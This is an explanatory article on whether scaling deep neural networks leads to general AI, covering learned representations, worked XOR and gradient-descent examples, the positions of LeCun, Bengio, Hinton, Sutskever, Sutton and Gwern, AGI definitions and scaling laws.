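# Does scaling learned representations lead to general AI? The positions since 2015

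## What a learned representation is and what it means to scale one

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. As it does so, it forms its own internal description of the data, which researchers call a representation. The language models behind today's chatbots work this way. Since 2015, developers have made such networks far larger and trained them on far more data. Some researchers expect this to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities. Others think that networks also need explicit symbols and built-in structure, or that they must learn from video and action because text is too limited a source.

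### How a hidden layer re-describes a problem

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for an input are the network's representation of it.

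The logical function exclusive-or shows why hidden layers matter. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Plotted as points, the four possible inputs form the corners of a square. The two that give 1 are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

A network with no hidden layer outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. It must also output 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), so b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first sum, so no choice of weights lets the network compute XOR.

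A network can have two hidden units between its inputs and its output, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and compute the output as h1 − 2·h2.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output h1 − 2·h2 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is still a weighted sum, the same kind of rule that failed on the raw inputs. It works here because the hidden layer has moved the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from opposite corners to the same position, and a straight line separates that position from the other two points.

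### How training finds the weights

In that example, a person picked the weights. Training finds them from training examples, using gradient descent. This method measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

Suppose the network above is correct except for the weight on h2, which is −1 instead of −2. For the input (1,1), the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, but the correct answer is 0. Take half the squared difference as the error, which is 0.5. The slope of the error with respect to the output is the difference, 1. The slope with respect to each output weight is 1 times the value that weight multiplies, so it is 2 for the weight on h1 and 1 for the weight on h2. With a step size of 0.1, and with the hidden layer held fixed for simplicity, the two weights change from 1 and −1 to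 0.8 and −1.1. The output falls to 0.5 and the error to 0.125. The same step also lowers the output for (0,1) from the correct value of 1 to 0.8, but the next update on such an example raises the weight on h1 again. After enough passes through the four cases, the weights settle at 1 and −2.

Weights inside the hidden layer affect the error only indirectly, so backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find their slopes. It multiplies the slope at the output back through each connection, one layer at a time, so that a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. Here the slope with respect to h2 is 1 × (−1) = −1, so a larger h2 would have reduced the error. The backward pass then uses this value to calculate the slopes for the weights that feed h2. The procedure is the same for a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers as for this one with nine, and in both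 cases no one specifies what a hidden unit should represent.

### What a good representation keeps and discards

Photographs pose a similar difficulty on a much larger scale. Two pictures of Samoyeds, which are white, rather wolf-like dogs, may have hardly any pixel values in common if one dog is asleep on a rug and the other is running through a park. But pictures of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same snow may match almost everywhere. A linear rule that works directly on the pixels cannot reliably group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. A useful representation has to preserve the small differences that distinguish dog from wolf and discard the large ones that come from pose, lighting and background.

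For decades engineers tried to write feature detectors with this property by hand, whereas a deep network learns them. In a network trained on images, units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular angles, units in the next layer to small arrangements of edges, and units in later layers to parts of objects and then whole objects.

Once a network has such features, similarity comes with them, and this is where it departs most sharply from older AI. A symbolic system, i.e. a program that applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, treats a symbol as something that is either identical to another symbol or not. Tuesday is then no closer to Thursday than to granite until somebody writes a rule that connects them. In a network each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and vectors can lie near one another or far apart. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for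 AI*, use the two weekdays to explain the benefit. If Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors, they will have very similar effects on whatever the network computes next, and much of what it learns about one day applies to the other automatically. (Rules have their own advantage, in that a rule with variables covers every case exactly, and the critics of pure scaling make a good deal of this.)

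Vectors of this kind are distributed representations, in which many features are active at once and each feature helps to describe many things. Three yes-or-no features, such as large, furry and tame, can distinguish eight kinds of animal, whereas a scheme with one unit for each kind would need eight units. With n binary features, 2^n combinations can be described, so twenty features cover 1,048,576. A network that has learned what "furry" and "tame" each contribute might therefore handle the two together even if that pairing never occurred in its training data. This depends on the data being made of parts that combine in regular ways. Finding out how many of the 2^n possible combinations a given network handles correctly requires experiments.

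### Pre-training and the quantities that grow

Labelled examples are expensive because people have to supply the labels, and each label carries little information. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log2(N) bits, or about ten bits for a thousand categories. The rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and receives a score for success, also convey only a few bits. Images, sound and video contain far more information about the structure of the world.

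Self-supervised learning uses unlabeled data. The developer hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it from the rest, so the hidden part serves as the correct answer. For a language model, the hidden part is a word or a fragment of one, and the network assigns a probability to each candidate in its vocabulary. The network can better complete "The capital of Norway is ..." if its representations reflect something about countries and cities.

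Pre-training is the general stage of training, usually on a task of this sort, before developers fine-tune the network for particular uses. Much of what the network learns may be irrelevant to those uses, which Bengio and colleagues accept where computation is cheap and labels are expensive. Most language models are pre-trained transformers. A transformer compares the vector for each word with the vectors for other words and adds in a mixture of them, weighted by how well they match, so "bank" can have one representation beside "river" and another beside "loan".

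Scaling a network means increasing one or more of three quantities:

- its parameters, i.e. the weights and constants that training adjusts;
- the amount of training data;
- the computation spent on training, which rises with both of the others, since every example has to pass through the network.

Developers can vary these separately, e.g. by training a small network for longer on more text, so a writer who says "scale" may mean any of them. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's error from these quantities. Writers disagree about whether scaling also includes raising inference compute, the computation that a finished model uses while it works on a problem. A model's performance doesn't depend only on its number of parameters. Bengio and colleagues note that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters,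 which they attribute to the way each layer recombines the features of the layer below.

### Within and beyond the training data

A network generalises if it does well on examples that were not in its training set. Researchers usually test this by holding back some of the data and scoring the network on it. This test assumes that the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same process produced both in the same proportions. Bengio and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, partly because people and other agents keep changing the world. They also observe that AI systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory.

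Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on cases that differ systematically from the training data. The exclusive-or network shows how it can fail. The function extends naturally to three inputs if the output is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If x3 is added to both sums with the same weight as the other inputs, the network gets seven of the eight possible inputs right. For (1,1,1), however, h1 is 3, h2 is 2 and the output is −1, where the correct answer is 1. The network was trained only on sums of 0, 1 and 2, and it fitted those cases without learning the general rule.

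People often do better, at least with new combinations of familiar concepts. Researchers call the ability to handle such combinations systematic generalisation. One of the main disagreements between the camps is whether larger networks acquire it.

### What "general" means

Participants in the debate have no agreed definition of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Later definitions use quite different measures.

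OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each 10 points, with a total of 100 signifying AGI. Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of scaling, both co-wrote the paper, so people who disagree about how to reach AGI can apparently still agree on a definition.

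On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory would still be badly impaired, and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. The 30-point rise is also a poor measure of what scaling achieves, because ten of those points are for handling images and sound, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models have since had stronger successors.

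The ten abilities don't include physical work, which is part of the economy, so a system could score 100 and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate the two ideas, using the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) says that current language models are already AGI. Its standard is breadth across domains and real competence within them. As Johnson summarises the argument for the University of California, it does not require perfection, a body or a human-like way of thinking, since no individual person can do everything either. Current models meet that standard. GPT-5 failed the one set by Hendrycks and colleagues, and its score of zero for memory would have been enough on its own to fail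 it. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) objects that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI, which it says always meant flexible competence in new situations. More test results would not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about whether lacking an ability disqualifies a system or only makes it different from a human mind.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar claim, that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the paper is more useful for comparing definitions than for judging current systems.

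One of the families that rejected the claim matters especially for scaling. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up skills at tasks it was not prepared for. Under this definition, extra training data can raise a model's performance without making it more intelligent, because the data count as preparation. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to measure this efficiency. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private set in the second version. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that when researchers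 test whole systems, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on the software around it.

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that when Huang made the claim on an earlier occasion, his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

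## What LeCun, Bengio and Hinton claimed in 2015 and amended in 2021

In May 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published a review of deep learning in the journal *Nature*. LeCun was then at Facebook and New York University, Bengio at the Université de Montréal, and Hinton at Google and the University of Toronto. They later shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Their review explains why learned representations should keep improving as data and computation grow. Its claims about general intelligence are much more cautious than those Hinton made in the press that month.

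### Why learned features gain from data and computation

If engineers write the feature detectors by hand, extra data can only improve the classifier that uses them. When the detectors miss the difference between a wolf and a Samoyed, training the classifier on more photographs won't fix that. Training a deep network adjusts every layer, so more examples can improve the features too. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton therefore expected many more successes in the near future, since deep learning "requires very little engineering by hand" and can easily make use of more computation and data. This is the closest the review comes to a claim about scaling. It explains why performance would rise, but not how fast or where the rise might stop.

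The main evidence was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about a million labelled examples. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) reports that a deep network cut the best error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%, where an answer counted as correct if the right class was among five guesses. Size explained only part of the improvement. The winning team also used graphics chips efficiently, chose the simple max(0, z) unit, made extra training examples by deforming existing ones, and applied dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training so that no unit can rely on particular others.

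LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also answer an old objection to large networks. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though much better settings exist elsewhere. The review replies that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, whatever weights they start from. Most of the flat places on the error surface are saddle points, where the surface curves up in most directions and down in a few. Bengio repeated the point in *Springtime for AI*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, writing that the problem shrinks greatly once a network is large enough. If so, a larger network can store more and is also easier to train in this respect.

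### Two exponential advantages

The theoretical argument is that deep networks have two exponential advantages over older methods. One is that a distributed representation with n binary features can describe 2^n combinations. Older language models, by contrast, counted how often each short sequence of words occurred. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word sequences, so almost all of them will be missing from any collection of text, and counting "Sweden exports timber" doesn't help a model predict "Norway exports timber". A neural language model gives the two countries similar vectors, so training on one sentence helps it predict the other.

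The other advantage comes from depth. For example, a layer can take one input x between 0 and 1 and compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. If this output feeds a second identical layer, the graph rises and falls twice and has four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers with two hidden units each, 20 in total, give 2^10 = 1,024 pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same graph needs at least 1,023 units.

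The deep network in this example can draw the graph's 1,024 pieces with few units because the graph repeats itself, though it could not draw every graph with that many pieces. Both advantages depend on data whose parts combine regularly, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton think many natural signals meet this condition. Speech, for instance, has a hierarchy from sounds to sentences, and images have one from edges to objects. A telephone directory has very little structure of this sort, so a deep network would have to memorise most of it, as any other system would.

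### Translation and the doubt about symbols

The boldest passage in the review is about machine translation. In the systems it describes, one network reads an English sentence a word at a time, updating a vector after each word. The final vector, which the authors call a thought vector, is supposed to represent what the sentence expresses. A second network starts from the thought vector and assigns a probability to each possible first word of the French translation. The system picks a word and feeds it back into this network to get probabilities for the next word, repeating until it produces a full stop.

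Nothing in this process resembles a parse tree or a logical formula that a programmer could inspect. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called the method "rather naive", but it had quickly become competitive with the best translation systems. They took this to raise serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference. They preferred the view that everyday reasoning consists of many simultaneous analogies, each of which makes a conclusion a little more plausible.

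Translation quality is indirect evidence for this. Good output doesn't show what form the intermediate steps take, and a network might learn something that behaves like a rule but that nobody wrote. A system can also choose many French words correctly from the few English words around them, so translation is an imperfect test of understanding. The results did undermine a stronger claim, that no system could translate competently unless its designers gave it symbolic expressions to work on.

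There was also an engineering problem, because a fixed-length vector has to hold a sentence of any length. The review acknowledges that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, have trouble storing information for long. Bengio and two colleagues had already proposed addressing this in 2014 by letting the second network look back at individual words of the original sentence.

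### How the review ends

"Deep learning" (2015) ends by predicting that major progress will come from systems that "combine representation learning with complex reasoning". It calls for new paradigms in which operations on large vectors replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wanted reasoning to happen inside the neural network, rather than in a symbolic program joined to it, and they didn't think anyone yet knew how to do this beyond simple cases.

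The review does not predict AGI or give a date for it, though Hinton and Bengio later offered dates. It also does not say that a large enough network would acquire complex reasoning without new ideas, so citing it as a statement that scale is sufficient would be a mistake.

Hinton spoke more freely to the *Guardian*. Android Authority (2015) reported on 22 May, six days before the review's publication date, that he thought Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. He said that thought vectors could give AI systems something like human common sense within a decade. By May 2025, AI systems could plainly hold natural conversations, but their common sense is harder to judge because researchers have no agreed test for it. Halfway through the decade, in an interview from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, Hinton agreed that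 common sense was one of the very important capabilities still to tackle (reproduced on downes.ca).

Bengio's 2016 article was more restrained. He noted that the best results still required close human involvement, since most training examples needed a label from a person. He wrote only that people seem to exploit some broad assumptions about the world, and that these might inspire machines with a form of general intelligence. He also noted that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation.

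### How the 2015 forecasts turned out

The review's forecasts are specific enough to check, at least against the position LeCun, Bengio and Hinton took six years later in their written Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*.

**Unsupervised learning.** In 2015 nearly all of deep learning's successes depended on labelled data. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected learning without labels to become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals discover the structure of the world mostly by observing it. They were right about language, where self-supervised pre-training was standard for the leading models by 2021.

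Video, which is closer to what an animal observes, proved much harder. The lecture explains the difference with an energy function E(X, Y), a number that a network assigns to a video X and a possible continuation Y. Training should make the number low for continuations that fit and high for those that do not. When the missing item is a word, there may be 50,000 candidates, and training can raise the energy of all the wrong ones together. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, each with 256 levels. That makes 256^196,608 possible frames, so a training method has to find the few wrong frames worth correcting. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called representing all the plausible continuations of a video an essentially unsolved problem. LeCun has since built a research programme around it.

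Researchers got better results with still images once they stopped training networks to predict pixels. They instead trained networks to produce similar vectors for two crops of the same photograph and different vectors for crops of different photographs. By 2021 this method had given excellent results on standard image recognition tests.

In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected systems to understand sentences and documents much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. Attention did become central, but a transformer can favour some parts of the text without having to select only one. For example, if three words have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the usual formula, softmax, gives the first word a weight of about 79% and each of the others just under 11%.

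**Recurrent networks.** LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also expected the systems that would learn to attend to be recurrent. This forecast failed, because transformers, which have no recurrence of this kind, had become the dominant design in many applications by 2021.

The 2015 review had already described what was probably the most important weakness of recurrent networks, which is that backpropagation multiplies the training signal by some factor at every word. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 words. If it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. The long short-term memory network reduces the problem with a memory cell that copies its own value forward with a weight of exactly one. In a transformer, any word can draw directly on any other word in the passage, so distance matters much less. A transformer can also process all the words of a training text at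 once, whereas a recurrent network must process them one at a time. This made transformers much better suited to the growth in computation that the review had assumed.

In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected much of the future progress in computer vision to come from networks that use reinforcement learning to decide where to look. These networks would copy the human eye, which has a small sharp region at its centre and moves it around a scene according to the task. The advances they described in 2021 were different, and included comparing image crops and placing transformers on top of convolutional networks (networks that apply the same learned detectors at every position in an image). These transformers give some regions more weight than others, but they learn to do so through ordinary gradient descent, without a separate learner that chooses where to look next.

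**Reasoning with vectors.** The 2015 review gave modest examples. Researchers had trained recurrent networks with an external memory to sort a list of symbols. Another network with a memory read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and could then answer a question about where Frodo was. By 2021, transformers had solved integrals and differential equations in symbolic form, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton found surprising. They still listed deliberate reasoning among the things deep learning did badly. Reasoning models released since 2024 write out intermediate steps before they answer. This fits the forecast fairly well in that nobody supplied the rules by hand, though those steps are in words and formulas.

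LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were better at predicting which abilities would matter than which mechanisms would provide them. They were right about attention and learning without labels, but wrong about recurrence and, at least until 2021, about systems that learn where to look. This is a reason to be careful with any forecast that depends on a particular architecture, including those by people who doubt that scaling will work.

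### What scaling could not fix, according to the 2021 lecture

Hinton and LeCun gave the spoken Turing Lecture in June 2019 (ACM, *Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun Deliver Turing Lecture at FCRC 2019*). The written version, *Deep Learning for AI*, which Bengio co-wrote, appeared two years later. By then scaling had become a research strategy of its own. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, wrote noticeably better text. In *Deep Learning for AI* the three authors accept that making a system larger often improves it dramatically, but they say current deep learning has fundamental deficiencies that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone", and describe three.

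The reservations predate GPT-3. On 9 February 2020, three months before its release, the three men gave individual talks and then joined a panel in New York, hosted by AAAI, a learned society for AI research. According to an attendee's account, Towards Data Science's *Why a major AI Revolution is coming*, all three agreed on deep learning's problems. Their remedies differed, as the headline of Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020) suggested, and each remedy relates to one of the deficiencies in the lecture.

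The first deficiency is the amount of data that networks need. Supervised learning takes too many labels and reinforcement learning takes too many trials, whereas people learn to drive with a few hours of practice. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton note that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a learner driver has already spent years watching how objects move. They ask how people learn so much from observation alone. LeCun's answer in 2020 was self-supervised learning with energy functions of the kind described above.

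In the interview on downes.ca, Hinton said that people have a huge number of parameters for the amount of data they receive, and that neural networks also do surprisingly well with many parameters and rather little data, though not as well as people. He described GPT-3 as a thousand times smaller than the brain. When the interviewer asked whether "scale" meant bigger networks or more data, he said both. He seems to have seen a lot of room for further scaling, though he agreed that it would not be enough.

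Networks also cope badly with changes of distribution, to which people can adapt after very few examples. Convolutional networks, for example, have difficulty with three-dimensional objects seen from new angles. In his 2020 talk, Hinton proposed a design called a stacked capsule autoencoder, which represents an object separately from its orientation. A nose keeps the same position relative to a face however the head turns, so a network that records the relationship between the parts should recognise the face from any side. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton add in their 2021 lecture that such a network should be much harder to fool with deliberately altered images. The proposal changes the network's design and doesn't depend on its size.

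The third deficiency concerns tasks that people solve through a deliberate sequence of steps. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this system 2 thinking, while system 1 is fast and effortless, as in recognising a face. According to the lecture, deep learning had succeeded mostly at system 1 tasks, and its use for system 2 was "still in its infancy". Bengio had devoted his 2020 talk to this subject. He wanted networks to form a small set of high-level variables and reason over them. For example, a single bit would represent whether a person is wearing glasses, a fact that an image spreads over many pixels.

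Bengio was concerned with this even earlier. His 2013 paper describes a task with two steps, such as detecting the objects in a scene and then working out whether several of them belong to the same category. Deep networks failed at it, as did every other standard method that he and a colleague tried. Once they had trained an intermediate layer to detect the objects, a deep network solved the task easily. So the network could represent a solution, but ordinary training did not find it. The task was artificial and the networks were tiny by later standards, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it does show that a network can have enough capacity for a solution and still fail to learn it, so a network's size alone does not establish that training will find one.

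The same paper contains an early argument for scaling. Bengio argued that a machine with human competence would need far more knowledge than the models of 2013 could hold, and that larger networks had consistently worked better when researchers took steps to prevent them from just memorising. But he also reported diminishing returns. He and Yann Dauphin counted how many training errors each additional hidden unit removed within a fixed number of training steps. The number fell as networks grew, eventually to less than one, which is fewer than a unit would remove by memorising a single misclassified example. Bengio concluded that larger models might be fundamentally harder to train. The work on saddle points soon made him more optimistic, and the later growth of language models suggests that the difficulty was not fundamental.

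That history is relevant to the 2021 claim because the lecture supports it in a similar way, by pointing to what existing systems do badly. Comparing people with the networks of one year cannot show whether a gap will close in networks ten or a hundred times larger. Showing that it won't would require measuring the gap across a range of sizes and finding that it stopped shrinking, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton report no such measurements. Their claim is also only about scaling "alone", so a later system that closed one of the gaps with a larger network and a new training method would be consistent with it.

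### Symbolic abilities without symbolic programs

The lecture ends with the relationship to symbolic AI, on which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had changed their position since 2015. In the review they doubted that understanding a sentence required anything like internal symbolic expressions. In 2021 they listed the goals of symbolic AI and said they wanted neural networks to achieve all of them. These goals include step-by-step reasoning, breaking knowledge into pieces that a system can easily recombine, and handling abstract variables, types and instances. Variables let the rule "if x is a parent of y, then y is a child of x" cover every family, including ones the system has never encountered.

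They wanted to obtain these abilities with vectors of real numbers, to keep the strengths of deep learning. Gradient descent can train such networks efficiently on very large datasets. Vectors can also link abstract concepts to perception and action, and they can handle uncertain data. TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* interprets the lecture as a rejection of systems that mix neural networks with classical symbolic programs. It quotes a video in which Bengio says some people believe that neural networks cannot solve certain problems without a return to the symbolic approach, "but our work suggests otherwise". Hinton told the ACM, the lecture's publisher, that he expected "radically new ideas".

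In the lecture, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also say that machine learning relies on inductive biases, which are assumptions that steer a system towards some solutions over others. They look to neuroscience and the psychology of deliberate thought for new ones to build in, rather than proposing that networks learn everything from scratch. In their account, designers would supply general tendencies, such as a preference for reusable pieces of knowledge, and training would still have to produce the concepts and rules.

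## The case for scaling as the main route to general AI

Some researchers went further than the 2015 review and argued that size was the main thing neural networks lacked. They first made this argument about perception, under fairly precise conditions, and extended it to general intelligence once large language models existed.

### Sutskever's case for large networks

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, was a research scientist at Google in 2014. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) claimed that if some setting of a large deep network's parameters gives good results, backpropagation will find it, provided the labelled training data contain enough information to determine the parameters. On this view, a researcher mainly has to ask whether a good setting exists.

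In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post from January 2015, Sutskever argued from the speed of the brain that scaling could match human perception. He reasoned that a human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, yet a person can recognise a face in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for about ten firings in a row. A ten-layer network also performs ten steps in a row, so a large enough one should be able to do anything a person does in 0.1 seconds. He added that the network wouldn't need to be impossibly large, because the brain isn't. He conceded that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, in which case the argument fails.

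He estimated how much data would be enough by counting the possible networks. If a computer stores each of N parameters in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32N) different networks. A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant implies that with somewhat more than 32N examples, each of these networks will have nearly the same error on new data as on the training data. If only four bits of each parameter matter, about 4N examples are enough.

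The translation system that Sutskever built with Vinyals and Le used networks with 384 million parameters, so even the lower estimate calls for about 1.5 billion examples. The theorem gives a safe amount of data, but the system worked with much less: 12 million sentence pairs, with 348 million French words. The word count is closer to a rule of thumb in Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on an early talk by Sutskever, which is to have about as many training cases as parameters.

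Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for an older phrase-based system. Size and data mattered a great deal, but so did how the problem was presented. When Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English words in reverse order, a single network's score rose from 25.9 to 30.6, a larger gain than the five networks' lead over the older system. They could not fully explain the improvement.

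The least secure step is the claim that training will find a good setting. Sutskever himself reported a counterexample. He could train a network to compute parity, the many-input version of exclusive-or, for 25 and 29 bits, but never for 31. He attributed this to networks first learning simple correlations between input and output, then using them to find more complicated ones. Parity has no simple correlations to start from, whereas photographs and sentences have many. In a 2015 podcast annotated by the newsletter Interconnects, he called the success of training an empirical fact that no theorem explains.

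His claim also covered only tasks that people do in a fraction of a second, and it required labelled data. In *Success is the only possible outcome*, Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) taught from slides credited to Sutskever. According to one slide, success is guaranteed with a large enough network, labelled training set and budget for graphics chips, but learning without labels is "still very hard". In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever said he couldn't even articulate what people wanted from unsupervised learning.

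Language models got around both limits. Self-supervised training takes its labels from the text itself. A model that writes one word at a time runs its layers again for each word, so it can take far more than ten steps to write a long answer. Sutskever had told Beyer that models that can do more steps in sequence should be more successful.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation had worked best "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, a researcher has a fixed amount of computation, and the obvious way to do better is to build in human knowledge of the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge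 starts to hinder progress.

His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, but also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then beat the statistical models. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed features.

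Sutton concluded that designers should build in only methods that can discover the complexity of the world, not their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries. This conflicts with LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's hope that the psychology of deliberate thought would suggest useful assumptions to build in.

The history better supports a weaker conclusion. Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can play any number of games against itself without interacting with the real world. Few other problems allow this. Sutton's own example from vision also keeps some human knowledge, since he says that modern networks use certain kinds of invariance and convolution, which treats every position in an image alike. Some built-in assumptions therefore remain in use as computation grows, and a designer can't predict from the lesson which ones will. Sutton recommends search and learning in general rather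 than language models specifically, and he later criticised language models for learning from human text instead of their own experience.

### The strong scaling hypothesis

The fullest statement of the position is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published in 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales and can be applied uniformly to many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger networks. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributes this belief to OpenAI. He says DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers still have to invent the components of a mind one at a time and can then scale each of them.

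Gwern argues that size should help because a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions. Those that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues are quick to learn, and a small network trained on little data learns only these. For instance, a table of memorised sums takes up less room than a procedure for addition when there are few sums, but the internet contains so many that the procedure eventually becomes the more compact way to predict them all. This suggests that networks generalise badly when their training is too easy, and that the remedy is a larger, more varied dataset and a network large enough to use it.

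He also argued that developers could afford to scale up by another 100 or 1,000 times, because GPT-3 was expensive for a machine-learning project but cheap compared with large scientific or military projects. Whether that would be worthwhile depended on how quickly performance improved with size.

### How scaling laws measure the improvement

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu had already measured this for several kinds of network in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger shares of the training data, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In all four fields, the error followed a power law, a·m^b, where m is the number of training examples and a and b are constants.

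The exponent b was between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation it was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8%, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. Much of the earlier theory had predicted an exponent of −0.5, which would mean that four times as much data halves the error.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered a but left b unchanged. A new design gave a one-off gain, while adding data kept reducing error at the same rate, which fits Sutton's account. But error falls so slowly with more data that a one-off gain can be valuable. A design that cut translation error by 10% would help as much as multiplying the data by 2.3.

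Researchers measure a language model's error as cross-entropy loss. The model reads a text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, in units called nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

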